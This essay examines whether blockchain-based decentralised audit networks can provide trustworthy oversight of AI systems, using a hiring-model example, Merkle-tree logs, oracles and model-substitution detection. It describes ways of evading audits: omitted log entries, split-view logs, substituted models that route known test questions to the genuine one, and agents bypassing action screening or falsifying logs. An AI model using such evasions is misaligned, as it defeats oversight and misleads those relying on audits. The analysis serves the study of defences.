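# Can Blockchain-Based Decentralised Audit Networks Provide Trustworthy Oversight of AI Systems?

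## AI audits, blockchains and the proposal to join them

In an AI audit, an outsider examines an AI system, or the company that built it, and reports whether the company's claims are true. A decentralised audit network, one proposed way to organise such audits, is a group of auditors with no single operator. Programs on a blockchain pick the auditors, pay them and penalise them, and the verdicts go into a shared record that no one party can rewrite. Supporters argue that the public should not have to rely on an AI company, or an auditor it picked, to vouch for the safety of its products.

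### What an AI audit is

Every audit involves a claim, someone who checks it, a standard to check it against, and people who will rely on the result. For example, a company might sell a model for ranking job applicants and tell its customers that the model does not discriminate between men and women. An outside auditor checks that claim. The employers who buy the model rely on the result, and so do the applicants, who have no say in any of it.

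The standard is hard to define. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and by some agreed measure 300 of the men and 200 of the women are qualified. A model that shortlists exactly the qualified people picks 30% of the men and 20% of the women. It passes if "does not discriminate" means that qualified people of either sex have the same chance, but fails if it means that men and women are shortlisted at the same rate. Someone has to choose between these definitions, because more testing cannot settle the question. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the academic blockchain initiative IC3 that Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels edited, that merely settling on a definition of fairness usually involves substantial trade-offs.

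An auditor provides assurance, which is evidence-based confidence from someone other than the developer that a claim about an AI system is true. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most capable general-purpose models. At level one the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at level four the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. The researchers place the best practice of late 2025 at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. They also separate verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures how a system or a company behaves. For example, an auditor would verify the vendor's claim that it removed names from its training data, and would evaluate the system by measuring shortlist rates.

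For a decentralised network, the distinction between checks a computer can settle and questions of judgement matters more. Anyone can recompute whether a file is the one the auditor tested and whether the arithmetic of the shortlist is correct. But two competent auditors with the same evidence can honestly disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, or whether a gap of ten percentage points is acceptable for a particular job.

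Some audits look mechanical but require checking a model's reasoning as well as its answer. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented patient, a 58-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat, whose risk of stroke two models score using a list of eight rules. Both correctly give him 2 points. One model applies each rule to the right entry in the medical notes, but the other confuses the man's age with his weight and a blood value, skips a rule, and infers high blood pressure from a kidney test although the notes state it. A program that compares final answers would pass both models. Only a check of the reasoning would catch the second model's errors, which could lead to a wrong score for a slightly different patient.

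### What the blockchain contributes

A blockchain, or distributed ledger, is a shared record. Separate parties keep copies of it and agree on the order of its entries, so that no single party can rewrite it. Allen and colleagues compare it to a public bulletin board where people can post notices but nobody can remove them. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written once its conditions are met, for example "when five auditors have voted, publish the result and pay them". A token is a unit of value tracked on the blockchain that serves as money, voting power or both, depending on the system. Stake is money, usually in tokens, that an auditor deposits before taking part. Slashing is the partial loss of that deposit when the network judges the auditor wrong or dishonest.

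Blockchains already use stake to discipline the operators who maintain the record. A computer can usually prove the offence, such as signing two conflicting versions of the same entry. Audit networks use stake to discipline auditors, but it is much less suited to them because their offence may be a mistaken opinion.

Data on a blockchain is public by default, and storage and computation are expensive because each computer that validates the record has to rerun every transaction. A hiring model and its confidential test data therefore stay off the blockchain ("off-chain"), and only a hash goes on it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. Unlike an encrypted file, which anyone with the key can decrypt, a hash can't be turned back into the original file. *DeFi TrustBoost* (2025) applies this arrangement to loan applications, storing encrypted explanations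 of each decision in the cloud and their hashes on a blockchain.

Checking such a record takes no judgement. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes a test in which researchers altered between 2% and 18% of the stored files at random. A program then recomputed each file's hash and passed the file only if the hash matched the one on the blockchain. The audit took longer when more files had been altered. A match shows that a file has not changed since it was recorded, but it cannot show whether the contents were true at that time, which blockchain developers call the oracle problem.

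### One audit, from request to verdict

TRUST, a design by Huang and colleagues at the University of North Carolina, Arizona State and Columbia, audits reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that some AI models write out before they answer. For the vendor's hiring model, a trace might be a few paragraphs about each applicant, written before the model assigns a rank.

The vendor submits a batch of these traces, and the network mixes them with traces from other companies so that auditors cannot tell whose they are. Software then breaks each trace into small pieces and assigns each piece to a type of auditor. A step such as "The advert asks for five years' experience and the applicant has six" goes to an ordinary program. A step such as "A two-year gap in employment suggests low commitment" should go to a person, since mothers often have such gaps. A smart contract draws auditors at random,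 favouring those with more stake, and sends each of them encrypted pieces through a file-sharing network. The auditors submit sealed votes and then reveal them, and the contract combines the votes into a verdict.

The blockchain records the verdict, a session identifier and the hashes of the pieces, but not the traces themselves. Finally, the contract pays auditors whose votes it classes as accurate and takes stake from those it classes as malicious, based partly on planted items with known answers. An employer considering buying the model can look up the result.

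Huang and colleagues designed the process so that nobody sees a whole trace, because a rival who collected complete traces could use them to train a copy of the model. This seriously limits checks of the hiring claim. Discrimination often shows only in the pattern across many applicants, which an auditor with one fragment of one trace cannot see. Someone, most likely the vendor, would have to assemble the shortlist totals separately and submit them for checking.

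Huang and colleagues' design is also less open than their vision. They want AI verification to be "open, permissionless, and resilient", with a place for anyone who deposits stake and demonstrates ability, but their network runs on a permissioned blockchain, where someone decides whose computers may maintain the record. A buyer of the hiring model would want to know who makes that decision.

### The case for decentralisation

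Proponents of decentralised audits start from how companies check AI systems now. A developer that tests its own model is, in Brundage and colleagues' phrase, "grading their own homework". It wants the model to be safe but also wants to release it before its competitors release theirs, and its safety teams come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, not a blockchain, but their account of current practice is among the best arguments for decentralised auditing.

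By that account, outside auditors solve only part of the problem. Developers take part voluntarily and have substantial leverage over the terms. An evaluator that hopes for access to a company's next model has a reason not to embarrass the company over the current one. Funding can create the same pressure, since evaluators depend on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples from financial auditing of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

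Much of what auditors find stays private. Evaluations typically run under confidential contracts whose terms even regulators rarely see. The reports developers publish with new models sometimes mention outside testers without naming them. An employer who reads "independently tested" in a vendor's brochure may be unable to find out who did the testing, what they examined, or whether an earlier, worse result was never published.

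Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, the first version of their design, turned complaints of this kind into four charges against centralised auditing:

- Robustness: a lone auditor, human or machine, is a single point of failure. One successful attack or one systematic bias can spoil every verdict it gives.
- Scalability: reasoning traces are too long and too numerous for people to read.
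- Opacity: when a company audits itself behind closed doors, nobody outside can confirm its safety claims.
- Privacy: the obvious cure for opacity, publishing the traces, hands the company's work to its rivals.

The 2026 version adds a criticism about teams of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks and pass work to one another. When such a team fails, the visible error often appears many steps after its cause, and an auditor who reads the whole log in order tends to blame the agent that last handled the answer. Huang and colleagues also note that a language model used to grade another is known to favour answers in a certain position, longer answers, and answers from its own model family.

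Tricia Wang heads the Advanced AI Society, which wants AI agents to prove they have authority for what they do, under a standard it calls "proof of control". She thinks human review is no longer practical once agents carry out trillions of transactions, and that only machines can monitor machines. Roberts (2026) reports in *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*, an article for *Fortune*, that Wang sees two usual answers to the question of whose machines to trust. One is "trust me, bro", where the public relies on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to contain their own agents. The other is "trust *those* bros", where it relies on an appointed third party such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Wang would rather depend on decentralised tools that require agents to show their authority and prevent them from falsifying their own logs. Roberts observes that the society includes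 many blockchain figures, so a sceptic could call the proposal self-serving. Its advisory board also includes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the technology theorist Clay Shirky.

Behind these particular complaints stands a general argument for decentralisation. In a system where no single party has meaningful control, an attacker has to corrupt many participants instead of one, and no one can quietly shut a participant out. Allen and colleagues describe a further benefit from the economics literature, which I think is underrated in the audit debate

 

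A company can make a promise believable by giving up the power to break it. Suppose the hiring vendor promises to publish its audit whatever the outcome. Under an ordinary contract, it can change its mind when the result is bad. It cannot do this if it has committed the model's hash and a deposit to a smart contract that posts the verdict automatically, and customers know this before the audit begins.

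These arguments support different conclusions. Wang's point about scale is a reason to automate monitoring, which a single company or government agency could do. The complaints about fees and secrecy are reasons to change who pays auditors and what auditors must publish. Brundage and colleagues list several ways to change who pays without a blockchain, including payment by insurers, a pool of money controlled by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. The case for a decentralised network also needs the premise that no appointed body would stay honest and independent, or that nobody will set one up in time. Whether people accept that premise will depend on whether they trust regulators and professional bodies or have watched them fail.

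### How the idea has fared so far

Proposals to join the two technologies predate today's agents. In *Integrating a blockchain-based governance framework for responsible AI*, Asif, Hassan and Parr (2023) reviewed how smart contracts could make automated decisions explainable and open to audit. They also warned that the contracts' code needs careful auditing, because attackers will look for flaws in it. Research has since grown, but mostly in the laboratory. In *SoK*, Kathia, Tasca and colleagues (2026) reviewed 53 peer-reviewed studies on combining AI with distributed ledgers and found none that demonstrated deployment at production scale.

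In the IC3 survey, Allen and colleagues consider the cryptographic tools useful for AI. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a computation ran correctly without disclosing its private inputs. Trusted execution environments are hardware-isolated parts of a processor that can sign a statement of which program they ran. Both can make it harder to tamper with an AI system's results, but Allen and colleagues acknowledge that neither requires decentralisation. A conventional audit firm could therefore adopt them without the rest of the proposal.

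Allen and colleagues judge that mainstream AI has yet to adopt decentralised governance in any real way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all explored ways of letting the public help decide how models should behave, but they have put little of this into practice. Allen and colleagues see no strong incentive for AI companies to give up control. Their evidence concerns decisions about training models, not auditing them, but the incentive problem applies to auditing too. A vendor that can pick a friendly auditor has little reason to submit to a panel of strangers unless a customer or a law insists. The survey's scepticism does not come from hostile outsiders, since IC3 has industry funding and Juels is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, a blockchain company.

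The survey plainly rejects the vendor's claim, because a model picks up bias from its data and training, and decentralisation changes neither. A public ledger could at most commit the vendor to a statement of which data and methods it used, giving outsiders something specific to dispute.

### Five requirements for a trustworthy audit

Five conditions have to hold before anyone should rely on an audit's verdict, whoever runs the audit and whatever technology they use. These conditions draw on the principles of expertise, independence and access that Brundage and colleagues set out, and on their point that standards need strong incentives behind them. Meeting one condition especially well does not make up for failing another. For example, however many honest experts review a system, they will still give the wrong answer if the vendor sends them the wrong file.

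1. True evidence. The files, logs and test results have to be genuine, and they have to come from the hiring model that employers actually use, not from a cleaner version the vendor prepared for the occasion.
2. Competent auditors. They need to understand both machine learning and hiring. Someone who can spot an arithmetic slip may not recognise that a postcode is standing in for ethnicity.
3. Independence. The vendor must not be able to choose, pay or punish auditors in ways that bend their findings. The same goes for anyone else with money riding on the verdict, including holders of a network's tokens.
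4. Sufficient access. Auditors have to see enough to test the claim. Querying the model with invented applicants may reveal a gap in shortlist rates, but finding the cause can take training records or the model's internals.
5. Consequences for failure. If the model fails, something has to happen: the vendor fixes it, customers stop using it, or an authority takes it off the market. An auditor who passes a bad model through negligence or for a bribe has to face a penalty too.

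## What a tamper-evident record proves and what it leaves open

A blockchain is most directly relevant to the first of the five requirements, true evidence. An audit of the hiring model relies on the applications, the scores, the auditor's test results, and the notes of who changed what. The vendor may be tempted to edit these files after a complaint. In a tamper-evident record, any such edit shows up when somebody checks.

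### Anchoring an audit trail

Suppose the hiring model scores four applicants and the vendor's software writes a log entry for each. A program hashes each entry with a standard function such as SHA-256, whose output is always 32 bytes long, to get H1, H2, H3 and H4. It then hashes H1 and H2 together to get H12, and H3 and H4 together to get H34. Finally, it hashes H12 and H34 together to get a single hash, called the root. This structure is a Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s. The vendor publishes only the root. If the vendor puts it in a blockchain transaction, developers call this step anchoring.

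Months later, an auditor wants to confirm that the third applicant's entry is the original. The vendor provides the entry, H4 and H12. The auditor hashes the entry to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, combines that with H12, and compares the result with the published root. H4 and H12 make up an inclusion proof, which lets the auditor check the entry without seeing the other three.

The proof stays small as the log grows, because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below. Twenty levels are enough for 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for one of them takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A list of all the hashes would take 32 megabytes. In a log of a billion entries, a proof needs only 30 hashes.

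Suppose the vendor raises the third applicant's score after the root is published. H3 changes, so H34 and the root change too, and the new root no longer matches the published one. In the tree of a million entries, such an edit changes 21 hashes, from the bottom of the tree to the root. To hide the edit, the vendor would need two versions of the entry with the same hash. Even if it prepared both versions in advance, finding such a pair would take around 2 to the power of 128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

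Anchoring is also cheap because one root covers a whole batch of entries. A vendor that publishes a root every hour makes 24 transactions a day, however many entries it logs. But the vendor can still rewrite the last hour's entries before it publishes their root. The root's date also shows only that an entry existed by then. If the vendor writes up a January test in March, the root proves that the entry existed by March, but it doesn't prove anything about what happened in January.

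### Entries that nobody logs

A complete log of the hiring model's 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants shows that it shortlisted 30% of the men and 20% of the women. Suppose the vendor's software leaves out 333 of the rejected women. The log now has 1,667 entries, and 200 of its 667 women were shortlisted, which is also 30%. The vendor builds a Merkle tree from these entries and anchors the root. Every entry is authentic and every inclusion proof works, but the log no longer shows the discrimination.

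A vendor can also log test results selectively. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing a noisy test by luck, a vendor that runs the test 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one pass, and it can log only that run. Some Merkle trees keep their entries in sorted order, which makes it possible to prove that a particular item is absent, but this helps only someone who already knows which item to look for.

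Catching an omission requires a second source that the vendor doesn't control. The employer's files might show 2,000 applications, for example. Or each applicant could receive a receipt and check that the log contains the matching entry. If each applicant had an independent 1% chance of checking, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one of the 333 missing women would notice. That chance would fall to about 10% if the vendor dropped only ten people, and lower still if the vendor could guess who was unlikely to check.

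Compliance software often leaves this gap for its users to close. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 bundle* documents a tool that packs an AI system's logs into hashed archives. The operator maintains an index of all the archives for a system, and this index is the only evidence that the logs are continuous over the system's lifetime. An operator could hide a month of unfavourable logs by leaving that month's archive out of the index.

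### The oracle problem

Even a complete log may be false, and smart contracts cannot check it against the outside world. *Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026) explains that every computer in the network must be able to repeat a contract's steps and get the same result. If each computer fetched a web page and the page changed between fetches, they could disagree about the state of the blockchain. Contracts therefore read only what is already on the blockchain, and a separate system, called an oracle, has to bring in everything else.

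A good oracle proves where data came from. Allen and colleagues give the example of a weather report: the oracle can ensure that the report came from a certain website, but not that it is raining. A common design has several servers fetch the data independently and combines their answers, which works as long as the share of malicious servers stays below some limit, such as a third. This protects against servers that misreport the data, but if the website is wrong, the honest servers will all report the same error.

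Even proving where data came from takes some work. An ordinary secure web connection protects data with a key that the user and the website share, so the user could forge a page and nobody else could tell. Newer oracles keep that key from the user. Allen and colleagues describe how a borrower could prove that a bank's website gives her a credit score above 700 without disclosing the rest of her report. Similarly, the vendor could prove that a set of hiring records came from the employer's personnel system. This would be an improvement over a spreadsheet that the vendor emails to the auditor, but it would not help if a recruiter had entered the wrong reasons for rejection.

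Physical evidence has the same weakness. Some cameras sign each photograph so that viewers can trace it to a real device. Allen and colleagues point out that someone can use such a camera to photograph an AI-generated image on a good monitor, producing a validly signed picture of something that never happened. In their words, a blockchain offers "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth". A blockchain also preserves honest mistakes permanently. The auditor can append a correction, but anyone who finds only the first entry will be misled.

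In some networks, people vote on what is true and are paid for voting with the majority, so trust in the result depends on the voters' incentives rather than on evidence.

### Proof of reserves

Cryptocurrency exchanges have tried to reassure the public with this kind of record. After FTX collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, Ledn, Nexo, Kraken, BitMEX and Gate.io all introduced "proof of reserves", according to Blockworks' *Crypto ‘Proof of Reserves’ Don’t Prove Solvency*. Binance did too, but switched to self-verification when its outside partner stopped serving crypto companies. Kraken claimed to hold $19 billion in Bitcoin and Ether, according to *Regulators caution crypto investors on proof of reserve reports*.

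An exchange is solvent if its assets cover what it owes customers. It can prove its assets well because the coins are on a blockchain and it can show that it controls the wallets. To show what it owes, it typically builds a Merkle tree of customer balances with a running total at each level. Each customer checks that the tree includes their own balance.

Imagine an exchange that owes $100 million and holds $70 million. It has at least three ways to hide the gap:

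- It leaves out $30 million of dormant accounts. As *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) notes, the proof remains mathematically valid.
- It invents a customer with a balance of minus $30 million, a flaw that *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023) identifies in Merkle-tree proofs.
- It borrows $30 million for the day of the snapshot and returns the money the next morning.

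Cryptography can close the second gap, since a zero-knowledge proof can show that no balance is negative without disclosing any balances. It cannot close the first unless enough customers check, and *LPOR* (2026) finds that the Merkle-tree version is hard for ordinary users to use. Outsiders also cannot recompute the exchange's total debts from the published hash. The third gap comes from a loan agreement that may never be recorded on a blockchain.

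Investor-office staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, raised the same points in their *Investor Advisory* (2023). They warned that proof-of-reserves reports "are not audits" and give the public no meaningful assurance. The reports likely ignore liabilities and borrowed assets, and they cover only one moment. The staff also objected that the exchange's managers choose, in some engagements, which procedures the outside firm performs, and can decide whether to publish the result. In those engagements, the firm reports only what it found, with no opinion on whether the procedures were sufficient.

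Exchanges are an unusually favourable case for this technology because half of the claim concerns assets that exist on a blockchain. The applicants, scores and auditor's tests behind a claim about a hiring model all exist outside the blockchain, so outsiders learn about them, as they do about an exchange's debts, only from what somebody chooses to record.

### Carbon credits

A carbon credit represents a tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has kept out of the air or removed from it, for example by planting trees. Several companies have put such credits on blockchains as tokens. This stops an owner from selling the same token twice, but the token's value still depends on the project and the paperwork behind it. In May 2022 Verra, a large registry of carbon credits, banned the creation of tokens from credits that its database had already marked as used up. The blockchain could not determine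 what those tokens were worth, because that depended on the rules of a conventional registry.

Esposito and colleagues propose a way to check the trees. A landowner submits signed satellite images every quarter, and an image classifier compares them with earlier approved ones and fails any parcel whose vegetation has dropped by more than, say, 5%. A cryptographic proof shows that the classifier ran as stated, and a human jury settles disputes. The researchers tested the idea on small neural networks and found that its cost depends heavily on how often disputes arise.

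This is a stronger answer to the oracle problem than a signed statement from the landowner, because the images come from someone else, but it still leaves room for error. A parcel that loses 4% of its trees each quarter passes every comparison with the previous quarter, yet loses 15% over a year. At ten metres per pixel, one hectare is only 100 pixels. No image can show whether the trees would have stood there anyway, which determines whether the credit represents any benefit. Audits of AI systems have similar limits when they use a test score as evidence that a model is safe.

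### Cheaper tamper-evident records

The simplest alternative to a blockchain is a signed hash chain. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before, and the operator signs the latest hash. Editing an old entry breaks every link after it. But the operator holds the signing key, so it can edit the entry, recompute the rest of the chain and sign again. Only someone who kept an earlier signed hash would notice. Proofs are also long, because linking the first of a million entries to the last takes nearly a million hashes.

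A transparency log combines a Merkle tree with outside scrutiny. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, protects the certificates that browsers use to confirm they have reached, for example, a bank's real website. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created false ones for Google and others. Issuers now submit certificates to public append-only logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates without these promises. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

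That rejection addresses the problem of missing entries. If a forger keeps a false certificate out of the logs, browsers refuse it. The hiring vendor's customers could do the same by having their software ignore any applicant's score that lacks a receipt from a public log. The vendor could then no longer score 333 women without logging them, though it could still log false information about them.

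Sigstore, an open-source project, runs a similar log for software. Developers sign what they release, the log records the signature, and users can check that a download matches the signed release. Allen and colleagues suggest publishing the hashes of openly available AI models on a blockchain so that users know they have an unmodified copy. A log like Sigstore's can do this without consensus, tokens or transaction fees.

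### Split views and witnesses

A transparency log has one operator, and a dishonest operator can keep two versions of the log. If a vendor's model fails a test, the operator can show the regulator a tree that includes the failure and show customers one that omits it. Both trees have valid signatures and produce valid inclusion proofs, and each can grow for years while staying consistent with its earlier versions. Nobody notices this split-view attack until a regulator and a customer compare root hashes.

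Independent witnesses routinely make the comparison. A witness is a computer, run by someone other than the operator, that stores the last root it received. When the operator publishes a new root, it must also supply a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the new tree contains all of the old one in the same order. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new root. Readers accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed.

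A bare majority of witnesses may be too few to prevent a split view. If readers require *t* signatures from *n* witnesses, any two accepted roots share at least 2*t* − *n* signers. Honest witnesses never sign two conflicting roots, so if the roots conflict, the shared signers must be corrupt. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one corrupt witness is enough, because two honest witnesses can be shown one tree and two the other, while the corrupt witness signs both. With a threshold of four, the attack takes three corrupt witnesses, but two witnesses going offline can stop the log.

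Most blockchains prevent split views through similar voting among the computers that maintain them, but they use more resources. This protects only readers who check the blockchain themselves or through someone they trust. A customer who looks up the verdict on the vendor's website could still be shown a different one from other readers. Blockchains are also hard to use correctly for this purpose. Allen and colleagues cite research on programs in secure hardware that rely on a blockchain to stop their host from showing different people different versions of their state. These programs often integrated the blockchain incorrectly, and integrating it correctly could slow the system substantially.

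A blockchain still has two advantages over a witnessed log. Its users don't have to agree on an operator, which matters if, for example, American and Chinese developers would never accept a log run from the other country. It also resists censorship. A log operator paid by the vendor might refuse an auditor's report of discrimination, and the witnesses couldn't help because they see only what the operator publishes. On an open blockchain, anyone who pays the fee can in principle post the report. Reliability varies between blockchains. Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, but Allen and colleagues note that some others have failed repeatedly.

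These advantages matter most for publishing verdicts and complaints, which someone may want to suppress. For the vendor's daily logs, a witnessed log would probably work as well as a blockchain. An auditor could also combine the two by posting the log's root hash on a blockchain once a day.

### Products on sale

Companies now sell such records for AI agents. AI Standards, founded in Alabama in 2026, announced a platform in November that screens an agent's actions before they run, monitors the agent, and anchors proof of each decision to the XRP Ledger, a public blockchain. IT Business Net's *AI Standards Announces Verifiable AI Governance Platform for the Proof Economy* (2026), a reprint of the company's press release, presents the platform as a remedy for logs that document what a company intended better than what its AI did. Fran Horvath, the company's chief vision officer, says that whether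 a business needs another platform "depends on what those systems can prove".

Screening actions before they run is the right place to start, because it makes them hard to leave out of the log. But screening helps only if the agent can't bypass it. If an employee gives the agent a second password or runs a copy on another account, the platform may never record the resulting activity. The press release includes no figures on how much activity the platform catches in practice.

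Google Cloud and Mysten Labs, the developer of the Sui blockchain, have announced a product in the same field, the Verifiable Agent Arbiter. Here too, buyers should ask whether an agent can act without leaving a record and who supplies the recorded facts. OPAQUE (2026) relies instead on cryptographic identities and protected hardware, which it says let a company prove what its AI did, what it ran and where. This goes beyond keeping a record unchanged because it concerns how the record was produced.

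### Logging duties and the right to erasure

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* will require high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that companies can spot risks and monitor the systems in use. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the sector laws in Annex I. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it less than a week beforehand, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

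Article 12 does not require hashes, outside publication or any other protection against editing, so a vendor could comply with an ordinary database that its own staff can change. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise.

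That exception matters for blockchains. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a rejected applicant can in many cases ask the vendor to erase her data, and companies must delete personal data once they no longer need it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, drafted advice on the conflict between these rules and blockchains in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2025). It adopted the final version, *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), on 7 July 2026. The board advises keeping personal data off blockchains as a general rule, and holds that a company cannot excuse breaking the GDPR by claiming that deletion is technically impossible.

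Hashing does not remove the problem. The EDPB treats the hash of personal data as personal data, and considers a plain hash insufficient protection on a public blockchain, because people can guess the original data and check their guess by hashing it. If a log entry consists of an applicant's name and the word "shortlisted" or "rejected", anyone who knows the name can hash both versions and see which one matches. A Merkle tree can leak in this way even if the vendor publishes only the root, because the proof that the third applicant's entry is in the tree contains the hash of the fourth applicant's entry.

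To remedy this, the vendor can add a salt, a long random number, to each entry before hashing it, and keep the salt secret. When the applicant asks for erasure, the vendor deletes her entry and its salt. The 32-byte hash stays in the tree, so all the other proofs still work, but nobody should be able to connect it to her. The board also accepts cryptographic commitments, a stronger tool with the same purpose. The law is unsettled on whether the remaining hash counts as anonymous. According to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the final guidelines missed the chance to clarify this after a recent ruling by the EU's highest court.

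Deleting the salt also prevents auditors from checking how the model treated that applicant. A vendor could therefore use deletion requests, real or invented, to remove some of the rejected women from the evidence. Auditors would need to compute the totals they care about before deletions begin, and to see how many entries the vendor has erased since.

Auditors also have rights over their personal data. A wallet address, the string of characters that identifies a user on a blockchain, is personal data if it can be traced to a person. A network that permanently records how each auditor voted and who lost a deposit therefore holds personal data about its members. Some respondents to the EDPB's consultation asked it to exempt certain public blockchains because they are decentralised. The board rejected this proposal (EDPB, 2026).

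The board prefers permissioned blockchains because it is easier to identify who is responsible for their data. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) reports that under the final guidelines organisations should depart from this preference only for documented reasons. This advice is awkward for an audit network because the authority that admits participants can also exclude them, so a permissioned blockchain gives up much of the censorship resistance that distinguishes it from a witnessed log. A log is also easier to retire, since its operator can start a new one each year and delete the old one once the law no longer requires keeping it, while copies of a public blockchain may survive for as long as anyone keeps them.

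## Proving that a stated model was the one tested

A log can be complete and unaltered and still describe the wrong model. The hiring vendor could give its auditor a model that treats men and women alike, collect a favourable report, and then score real applicants with another model. Researchers call this model substitution. The vendor might do it to hide discrimination or to save money, since smaller models cost less to run. Its engineers may not regard the change as cheating if they only compressed the model to save memory, or sent requests to a spare version while the main servers were busy.

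Many customers buy access to language models through resellers, and some resellers already substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that advertised OpenAI's GPT-5 at the official price, but the answers it returned matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model that costs far less to run.

### Detecting a substitute from outside

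Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether a customer who sees only a model's answers could notice a substitution. They replaced models with quantised copies, which store each weight (a number the model learned in training) less precisely. They trained classifiers to tell the original's writing from the copy's, but accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. In earlier research, such classifiers had told different models apart about 98% of the time. Exam scores hardly helped either. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, one large model scored 78.2% and its copy 77.8%. Asking a model for its name is also unreliable, because a hidden instruction can make it claim to be a different one.

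A provider can make a substituted model harder to detect by using it for only some answers. Cai and colleagues ran a statistical test that compares a provider's answers with those of the genuine model. When 20% of the answers came from a quantised copy of the model, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The strongest evidence available to an outside auditor came from log-probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each next word was. But many providers disclose few or none of these, and the auditor needs a copy of the genuine model's weights to produce log-probabilities for comparison.

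Outside tests have since improved. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, with no false alarms in 16 control tests. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give, and can detect a low rate of substitution with few queries. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates what share of the answers came from a substitute.

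These results weaken the case that outside testing is hopeless, but *KBF* compares a reseller with the model's official service, so it relies on that service being honest. In the hiring case, the vendor runs the official service itself. An auditor could record the audited model's scores for some invented applicants and submit the same applicants again a year later. Different scores would give the auditor good reason to investigate, but matching scores would not prove that the vendor still used the audited model for real applicants, because it might have recognised the invented ones and used another model for everyone else.

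### Committing to a model

Stronger remedies require the vendor to publish a hash of the model's weights during the audit. The vendor must later show that its scores came from the model with that hash.

The commitment has to cover everything that affects the shortlist. Otherwise the vendor could keep the audited model and have another program subtract points from women's scores afterwards. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a design for language models in which the provider commits to its hidden instructions, number formats and rule for choosing each word, as well as to the weights.

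Updates are a practical difficulty because changing a single weight changes the hash, so every new version breaks the link to the audit. The hash does not show whether a change is a harmless repair or brings discrimination back, so someone has to decide which updates need a new audit.

The vendor can then back up its claim in three main ways: by letting others re-run the computation, supplying a mathematical proof, or using hardware that signs a statement of what it ran.

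### Re-running the computation and settling disputes

In optimistic execution, a result stands unless somebody challenges it in time. The vendor runs the committed model on an applicant's file, posts the score and puts down a deposit. A challenger who also has the model and the file can repeat the run. If the challenger gets a different score, a referee must work out who is wrong, preferably without repeating the whole run.

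Allen and colleagues explain how the referee finds the disputed step by bisection. Each party keeps a hash of its computer's memory after every step. The two runs started from the same state and ended in different ones, so they must have diverged somewhere. The referee asks both parties for the state at the midpoint. If the states match, the error lies in the second half, and if they differ, it lies in the first. The referee keeps halving that part in the same way until one step is left. A billion steps take 30 rounds, because 2 to the power of 30 is slightly more than a billion. The referee carries out the last step itself and penalises the party that got it wrong. If each round takes an hour, the dispute lasts just over a day, which an audit can usually tolerate.

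Arbitrum and Optimism, two systems that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, settle disputes this way. Disputes about neural networks are harder to settle because the networks write to memory so often that updating a hash tree after every write would slow them down too much. Newer designs use larger steps, such as a whole matrix multiplication. Allen and colleagues note that in one of them, Verde, the referee must hold the entire program and perform such multiplications itself, which is too much work for a smart contract.

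Rounding causes a further problem, because computers keep a limited number of digits and the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and does the same after adding the other 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. AI chips add long lists of numbers in whatever order is fastest, and that order can vary between chips and even between runs. Cai and colleagues probably saw this effect when they compared commercial services with their own copies of two models. Even with the randomness in word choice turned off, the outputs never matched exactly across 100 questions.

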